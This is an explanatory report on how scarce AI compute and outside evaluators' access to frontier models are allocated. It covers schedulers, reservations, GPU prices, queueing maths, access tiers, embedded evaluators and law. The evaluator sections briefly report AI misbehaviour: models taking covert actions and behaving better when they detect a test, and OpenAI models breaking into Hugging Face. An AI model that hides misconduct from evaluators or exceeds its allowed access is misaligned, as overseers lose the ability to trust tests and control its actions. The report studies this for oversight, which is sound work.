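# Who gets scarce AI compute and audit access: reservations, priority and use-it-or-lose-it rules

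## What is scarce, who hands it out, and what an unused reservation costs

Artificial intelligence runs on specialised processors, and through most of 2026 there were too few to meet demand. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit, or GPU, a chip that performs many simple calculations at once. Training a large AI model takes more GPUs than one machine can hold, so companies and laboratories connect them in clusters of a few dozen to hundreds of thousands. The processing capacity of these chips is called compute, and it is usually measured in GPU-hours. A program that runs on 64 GPUs for ten hours uses 640 GPU-hours. In December 2026 S&P Global Energy, whose Platts service has long published reference prices for power and natural gas, began publishing daily price assessments for compute, in dollars per GPU-hour.

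### How a scheduler places jobs

A user of a shared cluster submits a job, which is a program with a request for some number of GPUs and a maximum running time, called the walltime. Software called the scheduler assigns jobs to GPUs. A job starts if enough GPUs are free; otherwise, it waits in a queue.

Zachariadis, Sayed and colleagues (2026), in *FAIR-Compute*, a study of how British research computing shares out its machines, describe how Slurm, a common scheduler, orders that queue. Every waiting job has a priority, a score that Slurm computes as a weighted sum:

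priority = w₁ × age + w₂ × fair-share + w₃ × service class + w₄ × size + w₅ × partition

Age is the time the job has waited. The fair-share term lowers the score of users who have recently taken more than their share. Past use counts exponentially less over time, so an old burst of heavy use soon has little effect. Service class is a label that gives some jobs better treatment, and the partition is the part of the cluster the job asks for. Administrators choose the weights, which is a policy decision even if they don't think of it as one. A university that raises w₂, for example, favours occasional users over heavy ones.

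Schedulers also use backfilling to fill gaps and pre-emption to settle conflicts. Backfilling lets a small job jump ahead if it delays no other job. If the top job needs 100 GPUs, and 40 are free at ten o'clock but the other 60 aren't free until noon, a 40-GPU job with a two-hour walltime (its time limit) can run in the meantime. This works only if walltimes are roughly accurate, and users often request more time than they need because the scheduler kills a job that exceeds its limit. Pre-emption is harsher because it stops a running job to give its chips to another with a better claim.

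A reservation is a right to use a stated amount of compute at a stated time without waiting in the queue. Others cannot use that compute during the reserved time, even if the holder leaves it idle.

When a machine is lightly used, the rule that orders the queue doesn't make much difference. Zachariadis and colleagues replayed job records from Anvil, a cluster at Purdue University, with about a quarter of its capacity in use, and waits were nearly the same under every rule. They then built an artificial, crowded workload, in which the average wait was 113 minutes under first come, first served and 81 minutes under a rule that ranked jobs by size.

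### Who hands out compute

Most buyers rent from cloud companies. Some are giants such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and others, known as neoclouds, specialise in renting out GPUs. One neocloud, Nebius, sells capacity in three ways, according to the German market report *Nebius Aktie unter Druck* (2026). Large customers hold most of it under multi-year contracts. Smaller customers can rent on demand at a list price. Unbooked capacity goes to a spot market, where the price can change every 15 minutes and Nebius can take a machine back at any time for a customer who pays more.

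AI companies also hand out compute internally, among their own teams and products. The research institute Ai2 divides thousands of GPUs, in clusters of 88 to 1,024, among about 150 researchers, according to its *Impactful scheduling for GPU clusters* (2026). Commercial companies often have to choose between research and paying customers. OpenAI closed its video app Sora partly to free chips for other products, and in March 2026 Anthropic cut how much its users could consume at peak hours. *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article that the Hindustan Times carried in April, reports both cases.

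Some AI companies also rent out computing capacity. In May 2026 Anthropic leased all of Colossus 1, a data centre with over 220,000 GPUs, from Elon Musk's SpaceX, whose Grok chatbot competes with Anthropic's Claude. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* (2026) suggests that SpaceX leased out the site partly because its mix of chip types is awkward for training.

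In public research, committees, more than prices, determine who gets computing time. British machines range from university clusters such as Apocrita at Queen Mary University of London, through regional centres and a national service, to the largest facilities such as Isambard-AI, and each tier has its own management. DiRAC, which serves physicists and astronomers, assesses about 67 applications a round and judges scientific merit separately from the case for the computing time. Zachariadis and colleagues found that such rounds take months from the call for proposals to the award letters. They think this manual review limits growth more than the hardware does. The American programme ACCESS instead awards credits that researchers can spend on various machines, at exchange rates derived from benchmark tests.

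Audit access is what an outside evaluator is given to examine an AI model or its developer: use of the model, information about it, time, compute and contact with staff. Compute is only one of these, so cheaper chips would not make audit access plentiful. The developer's engineers have limited time to answer questions, and confidential material becomes harder to protect with each person who sees it. The testing window, the days or weeks in which an evaluator may test a model before a decision about it, also closes when the developer wants to decide. An evaluator who holds a place in that window and barely uses it can keep another out, much as an idle reservation on a cluster can keep out other users.

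### How tight supply is

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said on 23 October 2026 that the company's cloud capacity was sold out for 2026 and largely sold for 2027, and that a good part of 2028 was sold too. He added that Amazon always keeps some capacity back for on-demand customers (CNA, *Amazon cloud capacity sold out through 2027, CEO Jassy says*, 2026). A newcomer who wants a large block from Amazon may therefore wait more than a year. Demand still exceeded supply on 17 November, according to Nvidia's interim chief, Colette Kress (IT Masters Mag, *Nvidia Q3 2027*, 2026). Demand also exceeds supply inside Ai2, where researchers at any moment have requests outstanding for two to three times the GPUs available.

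Rents show much the same pattern up to November. Chips normally lose value as they age, but between January and October 2026 rents rose 160% for Nvidia's H200, 120% for the newer B200 and 35% for the older H100, according to figures from the price-data firm Ornn in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* (2026). Customers renewing multi-year rentals of the H100 and H200 generation agreed to pay up to twice their old rate, Kress told investors, and rents for the recent B300 had climbed more than 60% since its introduction. Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026) reports both figures. Rents had started rising before the spring. In April the Wall Street Journal reported a price of $4.08 an hour for one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, up from $2.75 two months before. By then the neocloud CoreWeave had started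 asking smaller customers to commit for three years instead of one.

Contract prices for the B300, and for the GB300 systems built around it, then fell by 10% in November, the first monthly drop for many contracts, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. Musk replied that SpaceX saw prices falling for blocks of fewer than about 5,000 GPUs and rising steeply for large blocks with fast networks. IBTimes UK reported the exchange in *Actually Online Right Now* (2026). Musk has a stake in these prices because he rents out GPUs and was looking to rent more, but his remark is consistent with SpaceX's decision to cut its rate for small Blackwell clusters from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, which Sen reported in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* (2026).

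Nebius's price board shows how much rental terms affect the price. These are its average spot prices over the 30 days to 6 December 2026, beside its list prices.

| Chip | Spot, $ per GPU-hour | List, $ per GPU-hour | Spot as share of list |
|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | 6.03 | 9.50 | 63% |
| B200 | 3.12 | 8.50 | 37% |
| H200 | 1.56 | 5.40 | 29% |
| H100 | 1.34 | 4.50 | 30% |

Much of the price gap is presumably because spot customers can lose the machine mid-job. Spot prices also vary by region. On the evening of 6 December, a spot B300 cost $1.00 an hour in Britain and $17.10 in another European region.

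Some rented chips were idle in the same weeks that clouds were sold out. World Journal's *AI開發商後悔租借太多算力 開始轉售彌補損失* (2026), a Chinese-language digest of American reporting, describes a well-known AI start-up that had begun reselling GPU time it did not need. It also relays TechCrunch's interpretation that, because rental indexes had stayed fairly steady, the problem might be how compute is distributed rather than a fall in demand. This is only a reasonable guess, because the indexes draw mostly on neoclouds and miss much of what the largest cloud providers do.

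### What an idle reservation costs

Suppose a cluster has 1,000 GPUs. One team has reserved 400 but uses only 100. Other people's jobs fill the remaining 600, and more jobs are waiting.

Occupancy is the share of capacity assigned to someone. In this cluster it is 100%, because every GPU belongs either to the team or to a running job. Utilisation is the share of capacity doing computation. It is 70%, because the team uses 100 of the 1,000 GPUs and running jobs use 600. The team's other 300 GPUs stand idle while people wait. The team's reservation can be called nominal, meaning that it is held but little used while others wait for the resource.

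The idle chips waste 7,200 GPU-hours a day. If they were B300s, those hours would be worth about $43,000 at Nebius's December spot rate and $68,000 at its list rate. Who bears the loss depends on who pays. A team that rents the 400 GPUs from a cloud company pays for four hours for every one it uses, so it will notice the waste. A team inside a university or an AI company may pay nothing, and then the loss falls entirely on the people in the queue. Where teams are charged, the charge is usually based on the wrong thing. Zachariadis and colleagues found that research facilities almost universally charge for occupancy, which rewards asking for too much.

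The figure of 300 is an upper limit on the waste. If nobody were queuing, the idle chips would not delay other users' work. If the only waiting job needed 500 connected GPUs, freeing 300 would not be enough to start it. Some idle capacity is also useful for a team that must respond quickly when something breaks.

The most common documented reason for holding 400 GPUs and using 100 is precaution. The holder expects to need the chips later and doubts that it could get them back. Ai2's researchers could not start debugging jobs fast enough when a problem arose, so some of them kept GPUs at hand by running jobs that did nothing, which Ai2 calls "squatting". Ai2 later gave important projects sole use of blocks of GPUs, but those sat idle too, because teams are ready to run experiments at different times. Companies that rent GPUs on the market have the same fear. According to SemiAnalysis' *The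 Great GPU Shortage* (2026), by the spring of 2026 customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September, so a company that gave up a cluster could not count on replacing it before autumn. Precaution can also lead companies to reserve too much. Brokers told The Information, for *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* (2026), that some AI start-ups seemed to have committed to more servers than they needed.

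Speculators hold capacity in the hope of reselling it at a higher price. H200 rents rose 160% in ten months, so anyone who had locked in a January rate could have profited. But a GPU-hour cannot be stored, so a speculator who leaves chips idle loses that day's rent for good and would do better to sublet them by the week while waiting. Traders may soon have an easier way to bet on prices. Semafor's *The future of AI is an AI futures market* (2026) explains that two large exchange operators, ICE and CME Group, plan futures contracts on GPU rents. A trader can hold many such contracts without keeping chips from anyone. Speculation therefore looks like a weak explanation for idle GPUs, but a better one for long contracts held by people who never meant to use the chips.

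The remaining motive is to keep capacity from a competitor. This makes sense only if delaying the competitor is worth more than the rent on the idle chips, and if the competitor cannot get capacity elsewhere. SpaceX rents capacity to both Anthropic and Google, which is evidence against this motive, but only from one company. Blocking would also be hard to prove, because chips sit idle whether a company reserved them out of caution or to block a rival.

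The motive affects which remedy would work. A cautious team may release its chips if it can be sure of getting them back within minutes, but that promise would not persuade a company that is holding chips to block a rival.

There are four main ways to decide who should come first. Defenders of firm reservations would let the team keep its 400 GPUs, arguing that nobody can plan a long training run on chips that may be taken away. Under a use-it-or-lose-it rule, the team would lose some of them if its use stayed low. With budgets and prices, the team would pay for the idle 300 with money or credits it could spend on something else, and might be allowed to resell them. If access were ranked by purpose, an administrator would compare the team's work with the work in the queue and serve the more important first.

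They disagree largely about facts, such as whether anyone can verify use when a job that does nothing still counts as occupancy, and whether the threat of forfeiture leads holders to waste capacity just to keep it. Requiring deposits and proof of readiness before granting a reservation may work better than policing use afterwards. It is far from clear that rules made for chips would also work for audit access, where much of what the developer allocates is its own staff's time.

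## How outside evaluators get access to AI models today

An evaluator who wants to test an unreleased AI model needs the developer's permission, because the model runs only on computers the developer controls. Evaluators include METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own and how they might go wrong; Apollo Research, which looks for models that deceive their developers; and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests for dangerous abilities such as hacking. All of them need several things from the developer at once, and a shortage of any one can spoil a test.

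| What developers ration | At the low end | At the high end | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Sending prompts and reading answers | Inspecting the model's internal states and retraining it | The developer |
| Information | Published documents | Training data, internal test results, talks with engineers | The developer, which can often redact the evaluator's report too |
| Testing window | No time before release | More than 20 working days | The developer, when it sets the release date |
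| Rate limits and compute | One capped connection that several testers share | Enough compute for long, repeated tests | The developer, though the evaluator's budget also sets a limit |
| Places inside the company | None | A desk, company hardware and access like an employee's | The developer, which may approve each person |

In July 2026, some testers said they were getting far less time with models before release than they used to, in some cases days instead of weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. The article adds that researchers often get a single endpoint, the connection through which their programs query the model. It is rate-limited and shared with other testers, so researchers soon hit the cap and cannot run large evaluations in time. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that companies give access voluntarily, so testers "have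 to stay on their good side". He thinks this is why testing windows are short and connections limited.

Short access periods had drawn complaints before. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. It also explains that a developer might resist a longer period because its own employees have to oversee the evaluation and the release may be delayed.

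### How deep the access should go

Charnock and colleagues divide model access into three kinds. With black-box access, an evaluator can send prompts and read the answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next word. With white-box access, the evaluator can see the activations (the numbers the model computes while producing an answer) and fine-tune the model (train it further to change its behaviour).

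Charnock and colleagues combine model access with information to define three levels. AL1, black-box access with minimal information, might be enough for a minor update. AL2, grey-box access with substantial information, would suit a release with a large jump in ability. AL3, white-box access with comprehensive information, is for cases such as a release decision that depends on the test results. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining what that means in practice, though it mentions "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes. Charnock and colleagues believe these phrases correspond to AL1, AL2 and AL3 respectively, and that the match may change over time.

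Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that outside evaluators should get white-box access now. Its reason is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use and behave better during the test. In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. When Apollo removed passages suggesting that the model was being tested, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When Apollo inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Evaluators with only black-box access could not have run this experiment because they cannot edit a model's reasoning.

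A model can also be aware of a test without writing it down, so evaluators who read only its reasoning can miss this. Anthropic examined the internal states of its Mythos Preview model and found unstated awareness of being tested in 6.5% of cases, compared with stated awareness in 0.8%. Apollo therefore wants outside evaluators to have raw reasoning, activations, the ability to fine-tune the model, and versions of it with weaker safeguards. It also wants them to get an equivalent of whatever the company's own evaluators used, unless the company can show that it is unnecessary.

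Apollo wants European regulators to treat this as "state of the art" access, whereas Charnock and colleagues place white-box access one step higher, among the more innovative methods. The Code requires state-of-the-art evaluations, so under Apollo's reading this access would be close to expected rather than optional. Apollo sells evaluations and would benefit. Still, the o3 result is good evidence that a black-box test can make a model look better behaved than it is. It is weaker evidence that outsiders must run the tools themselves, since Anthropic's own staff produced the Mythos figures and could in principle run the same analysis at an evaluator's request, though the evaluator would then have to trust the company's work on the point in dispute.

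### Why a test needs compute

A model's score depends partly on how much computation it may use during a task. Evaluators measure this in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes, and usually stop an attempt when it reaches a fixed budget. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from AISI, examined how much these budgets lead evaluators to underestimate models' abilities.

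The study gave six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, tasks from five benchmarks. Each model attempted every task ten times, five with feedback on whether each answer was right and five without. Each attempt had a budget of between 5 million and 30 million tokens, and the model could submit up to 999 answers. When a model's working memory filled up, the software replaced the earlier steps with a summary. The table shows the average gain relative to the budgets that published evaluations normally use, or the top of the range where those budgets vary.

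| Benchmark | Usual budget, tokens | Budget in the study, tokens | Average gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (software) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

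The two large gains varied between models, with a spread of 10 or 11 points, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. The software gains look small partly because evaluators already use large budgets for software tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary for a wider audience, reports a gain of about 25% for software, but this is measured from 1 million tokens, near the bottom of the usual range.

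Performance did not level off on hacking tasks, which matter more for safety. McFadyen and colleagues reanalysed earlier AISI tests of ten models on 71 short hacking tasks and found that all ten were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. In The Last Ones, a longer simulated attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, no model finished with a budget below 30 million. AISI also estimated the length of hacking task, in human working time, that the best models complete 80% of the time. That length was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. An evaluator limited to the smaller budget will therefore underestimate how dangerous the model would be in the hands of a well-funded attacker.

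*Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* ran each of 107 tasks five times in its full evaluation, with up to 50 million tokens per run, or up to 26.75 billion in total. If a developer's endpoint allowed 1 million tokens a minute, day and night, that evaluation would take up to 18.6 days. In a five-day window, one team could complete about 27% of it, and three teams sharing the endpoint equally could each complete about 9%. These are worst cases, since a run that succeeds early can stop early.

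Evaluators can avoid some of this compute use. The same paper found that 20 runs cut off at 1 million tokens were enough to tell successive generations of models apart. But new models also solve new tasks, and it is hard to predict which ones from short runs. An earlier study by AISI found that the number of tokens used per success first falls as the token budget grows and then rises, because the extra tokens go to attempts that have already failed. An evaluator with limited compute might do best to run short tests on many tasks and save the long runs for the hardest ones.

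### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company with access like an employee's. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting such evaluators, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, and OpenAI's Sam Altman made the same pledge. At the end of the month President Trump unveiled the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* says the Accord is not legally enforceable. Signatories agree to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, which each company still picks for itself. The Accord does not establish a common auditor or specify a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI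 accord*.

The companies and the evaluators then argued about what evaluators could publish. As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over this, people familiar with the talks told Reuters (*Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, The Indian Express). Anthropic says this does not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI says it was not seeking approval over full reports. By 8 October, Anthropic's position had reportedly softened.

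A week later Anthropic published its terms. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and internal access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessors. They can't access customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories that the two organizations agreed on beforehand, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. The six work separately from the rest of METR, so even colleagues on other Anthropic projects can't see their material.

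METR is the only evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three access tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier get less access but can publish on similar terms. Those in the lowest tier study a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is currently in the lowest tier, reviewing one chapter of a risk report, and Anthropic says it may widen SecureBio's access afterwards. Anthropic looks for evaluators with expertise and financial and operational independence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The tiers therefore work as a rough priority system, in which evaluators move up by earning the trust of the company they examine.

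METR ran a pilot assessment at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from 16 February to 16 March 2026. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the section of Anthropic's February risk report on the danger from AI that automates research. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version along the lines they had discussed.

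In a deeper study in the autumn, some METR staff spent several months examining how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. They concluded that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that nobody could have shown this from public models alone, because the acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included. Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks and some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions about risk.

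A separate METR review, published on 20 October, examined Anthropic's claim that misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophe as of July. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the method but affirmed that the risk was low. Its main reason was that the models were not yet capable enough. Examples missing from the public version led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Deep access therefore changed what the evaluators believed, but outsiders have to take part of the reasoning on trust.

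OpenAI's arrangement with outside evaluators is narrower. On 16 November it signed agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have a team of six inside the company for four months, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can report that OpenAI refused to confirm. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and will set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

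In many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessors' teams and chooses which employees they may speak to. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that this falls well short of the employee-like access Altman promised. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but Mowshowitz, who welcomes the agreements, makes the same criticism.

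Even a cooperative company can leave evaluators short of time. In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated. OpenAI first gave them two days on site and later invited them back twice, for six days in total. They had so much material to read that they relied on AI agents for much of the analysis, though they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than human researchers'.

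### What the law requires

European law comes closest to requiring AI developers to give outside evaluators access. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate those models. Companies can sign a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. The Code commits them to giving outside evaluators appropriate access, information and time, though each company still chooses which outside evaluators to work with. It is more specific about a company's own evaluators, whose access should include the model's reasoning, activations and gradients where appropriate.

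California's SB 53 relies on disclosure. A large developer must publish how it assesses catastrophic risks, including how it uses third parties, and report how far outside evaluators were involved. A company that involved none could apparently comply by saying so. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, takes much the same approach. Neither law gives outside evaluators a right to test a model. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposed federal legislation with embedded evaluators as one of its five principles.

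### A few evaluators or many outsiders

Embedding gives a handful of people very deep access. In *Model access for third-parties*, Nardo (2026) wants access to be much wider, so that outside researchers can use the same models as company staff. Nardo calls this model access parity and lists evaluators, forecasters, grantmakers, academic laboratories and people who build defences against cyberattacks among the possible beneficiaries.

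The argument depends on how far public models trail the best internal ones. Nardo expects a gap of three to six months, which would matter more and more if AI keeps speeding up research. In one forecast Nardo cites, the best internal model of February 2029 makes software research 84 times faster, while a model six months older makes it 3.3 times faster. Nardo thinks these figures overstate the gap for outsiders, many of whom do work that AI speeds up less. Even so, access to the same models might be worth more to outside organisations than ten times as many staff.

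Nardo names five causes of the gap, from most to least serious: companies may never release a model, may release it late, may add safeguards that get in the way, may charge too much or cap use, and may reserve fine-tuning for themselves. Amodei's November promise to wait 14 days before using each new model for capabilities research would delay insiders but would not by itself give outsiders access. Nardo is optimistic that philanthropists could pay if companies sold access without a markup. That looks less plausible now than it did in July, because Amazon's capacity is sold out through 2027 and money may not be enough to get the chips.

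The argument for limiting access to a short list of evaluators is that extra chips would let more teams query a model but would not give its engineers more time to help them. One reply to Nardo distinguishes using a model to get work done from studying the model itself, which requires fine-tuning and access to internals that ordinary users don't need. Nardo accepts that three to five organisations might account for most of the value of parity and, in *Third-party model access* (2026), lists which organisations should have priority as an open question.

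It is hard to tell who has priority now, because evaluators don't always disclose their access. In the discussion under Nardo's post, one participant reported that Apollo could not use Anthropic's Fable model without its strict filters on AI research. Another pointed out that METR had publicly confirmed unfiltered access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Nardo defended silence about special access, arguing that companies may be less willing to grant it if other groups then start asking. A critic replied that companies can easily refuse such requests. The critic seems right, and secrecy also makes it hard for an organisation to argue that it deserved access more than others, because it does not know what they received.

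Security is the main argument against wide access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report from the British defence think tank RUSI, identifies seven risks. An outsider, or someone who steals an outsider's password, might copy the model, reconstruct its abilities, tamper with it or learn to bypass its safeguards. Confidential material might leak by accident, unauthorised people might obtain credentials, and access might continue after the work that justified it has ended. The report draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts and was supported by Google. To make outside evaluation safer and more common, it recommends controls such as giving each person only the access a task requires and setting an end date. An end date is different from a use-it-or-lose-it rule, under which access would lapse if nobody used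 it.

A company already has to guard against the same risks from its own staff. One reply to Nardo suggests that if, say, one outsider had access for every five employees who did, the risk need not rise much. That seems reasonable for people who only query a model, but less convincing for evaluators who see training methods at several companies and could carry that knowledge from one to another, even by accident.

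As a precaution, the companies and evaluators have discussed barring people embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would make evaluators scarcer. METR has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it would need a separate team for each. A smaller evaluator with only one qualified team could work at only one company at a time.

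## The case for firm reservations

A team that holds 400 GPUs and uses 100 of them may be about to start a job that needs all 400. Training a large model usually requires all the job's GPUs at once, because at each step every GPU does its share of the work, exchanges results with the others and waits for the slowest. Meta used 32,000 GPUs to train its Llama 4 Behemoth model, according to *SCOUT* (2026), a study of failures in such runs. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), which analyzed a 504-GPU cluster, concluded that the scheduler has to allocate all the machines a job needs or none.

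This makes it risky for the team to give chips back. Suppose it released 300 GPUs on Monday and needed them again on Thursday. Other people's jobs would end at different times, so the scheduler would have to hold each chip that came free until all 300 were available. Short jobs could use some of the held chips in the meantime, but the team might still wait much longer for 300 connected GPUs than for a single one.

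Large runs also need spare machines. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs, the system had 419 unexpected failures in 54 days, or about one every three hours. *MoFa* (2025), which cites these figures, notes that one failed GPU can halt the whole job. A team with spares can swap one in and restart, but the spares look like waste until a failure occurs.

Some needs are also urgent and impossible to schedule. *Optimize unused capacity with Amazon EC2 interruptible capacity reservations*, a guide from Amazon's cloud business, gives the example of a trading team that leaves about 60% of its reserved servers unused at night and on weekends. When markets turn volatile, the team needs all of them within minutes.

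### How much slack is worth

Even without emergencies, a machine that is almost never idle makes its users wait. Take a single server that runs one job at a time, in order of arrival. Let ρ be the load, the share of time the server is busy. If jobs arrive at random and their lengths follow an exponential distribution (many short jobs and a few long ones), then in the long run:

mean wait = mean service time × ρ / (1 − ρ)

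The average number of jobs at the server, including the one it is running, is ρ + ρ² + ρ³ + … = ρ/(1 − ρ). A new job must wait for all of them, and each takes one service time on average. This is true even of the job already running, because when job lengths are exponentially distributed, a job's expected time left doesn't depend on how long it has run.

The average wait is 4 times the average job length at 80% load and 19 times at 95%. If the average job takes two hours, the average wait rises from 8 hours to 38.

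Waits are much shorter with more servers, because a new job can start as soon as any server is free. The table gives the mean wait, measured in service times, under the same assumptions about arrivals and job lengths.

| Load | 1 server | 2 servers | 100 servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 1.8 | 0.001 |
| 90% | 9 | 4.3 | 0.02 |
| 95% | 19 | 9.3 | 0.1 |

A cluster with 1,000 GPUs may need more slack than its size suggests. If every job needs 500 GPUs, the cluster can run only two jobs at a time, so the two-server column applies. Real workloads are also less regular than the formula assumes. In *DeepShare*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied a university cluster where most jobs arrived in working hours and jobs longer than four hours used 73% of GPU time. Both patterns tend to lengthen waits.

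Runway, a company that makes AI video models, uses queueing theory to decide how many GPUs its products need. *Borrowing the Night* (Dorsey and Kafonek, 2026) gives an example in which 100 GPUs can each serve one request a second, and 95 requests arrive every second. A burst of 110 requests a second for two minutes leaves 1,200 requests waiting. After the burst, the GPUs can clear only five of the waiting requests a second, so they need another four minutes to catch up.

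Dorsey and Kafonek also give a rule of thumb for how many GPUs a pool needs, which is the average number that would be busy plus a safety factor times the square root of that average. By their estimate, a pool of 4 GPUs can safely run at about 70% load and a pool of 400 at above 95%. This complicates the case for firm reservations, because teams that share a pool need less spare capacity in total. Suppose ten teams each keep 36 GPUs busy on average, and the safety factor is 1. Separately, each team needs 42 GPUs, or 420 in total. If they share, they need 379. The rule is therefore a good argument for keeping spare GPUs, but a weaker one for reserving them separately for each team.

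The formula also stops working when demand exceeds supply, as it does at Ai2, because the queue then grows without limit and someone has to turn requests away. A reservation protects its holder from being turned away, but means that more of everyone else's requests are.

### Long contracts and who gets them

Cloud companies want certainty too, because they have to pay for data centres before they can rent them out. CoreWeave finances construction against long-term contracts. According to its *2025 Annual Report*, its backlog of contracted revenue grew from $15 billion to $66.8 billion during the year, and the average contract length rose from four years to five. OpenAI, one of its customers, committed in March 2025 to pay CoreWeave up to about $11.9 billion through October 2030.

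Anthropic's commitments are far larger. Its prospectus lists $895.4 billion in computing and chip deals through 2045, most of which it cannot back out of, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom’s most vital resource*. The total includes $121.3 billion to Google, $120.5 billion to SpaceX, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. Observer's *Dario Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026) recounts earlier Reuters reporting on a confidential filing with a smaller total, in which about 80% of the obligations were non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. One exception was the SpaceX deal, which Anthropic could largely cancel with 90 days' notice.

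Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), so it has to guess how much its customers will want. A cloud company has little financial reason to care whether the chips are busy if it gets paid either way. But few buyers would promise to pay for chips for ten years if they could lose them after a slow month, and without such promises cloud companies would find it harder to borrow and build.

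The best-known minimum for smaller customers comes from a report by Aaron Holmes, Anissa Gardizy and Stephanie Palazzolo in The Information on 24 April 2026, which said Microsoft and other cloud companies were diverting GPUs to internal teams and bigger customers. According to Wallstreetcn's account of the report, *算力 “阶级森严”* (2026), Microsoft had begun to require anyone renting Nvidia's Blackwell chips to take at least 1,000 for at least a year. At $3.70 per chip per hour, a price one start-up paid that spring, this would cost about $32 million. Microsoft gave priority to the roughly 1,000 customers with the highest cloud spending, and customers waited weeks to months even for older chips. Microsoft did not immediately reply to a request for comment, according to MT Newswires' *Microsoft Tightens Grip on Nvidia GPUs, Pressuring AI Startups* (2026).

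The start-up that paid $3.70 was Krea, which makes image-generation software. Six months earlier it had rented hundreds of Blackwell chips at $2.80 an hour. When it wanted more, some salespeople stopped answering its calls and others demanded a three-year contract before they would negotiate. It eventually got a one-year contract at a 32% higher price. Lightning AI, a smaller cloud company, had about 40,000 GPUs online and orders for about 400,000 from some 40 customers.

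Terms were no easier by October, when cloud companies often wanted up to 30% of a multi-year contract upfront and sometimes a guarantor as well, according to *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*, a Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan Times. One start-up backed by the investment firm Y Combinator needed 120 GPUs for two months and could not find a suitable contract, so the firm set up a cluster for its companies. The shortage would exist without long contracts, but they largely determine who bears it, and newcomers with small, temporary needs fare worst.

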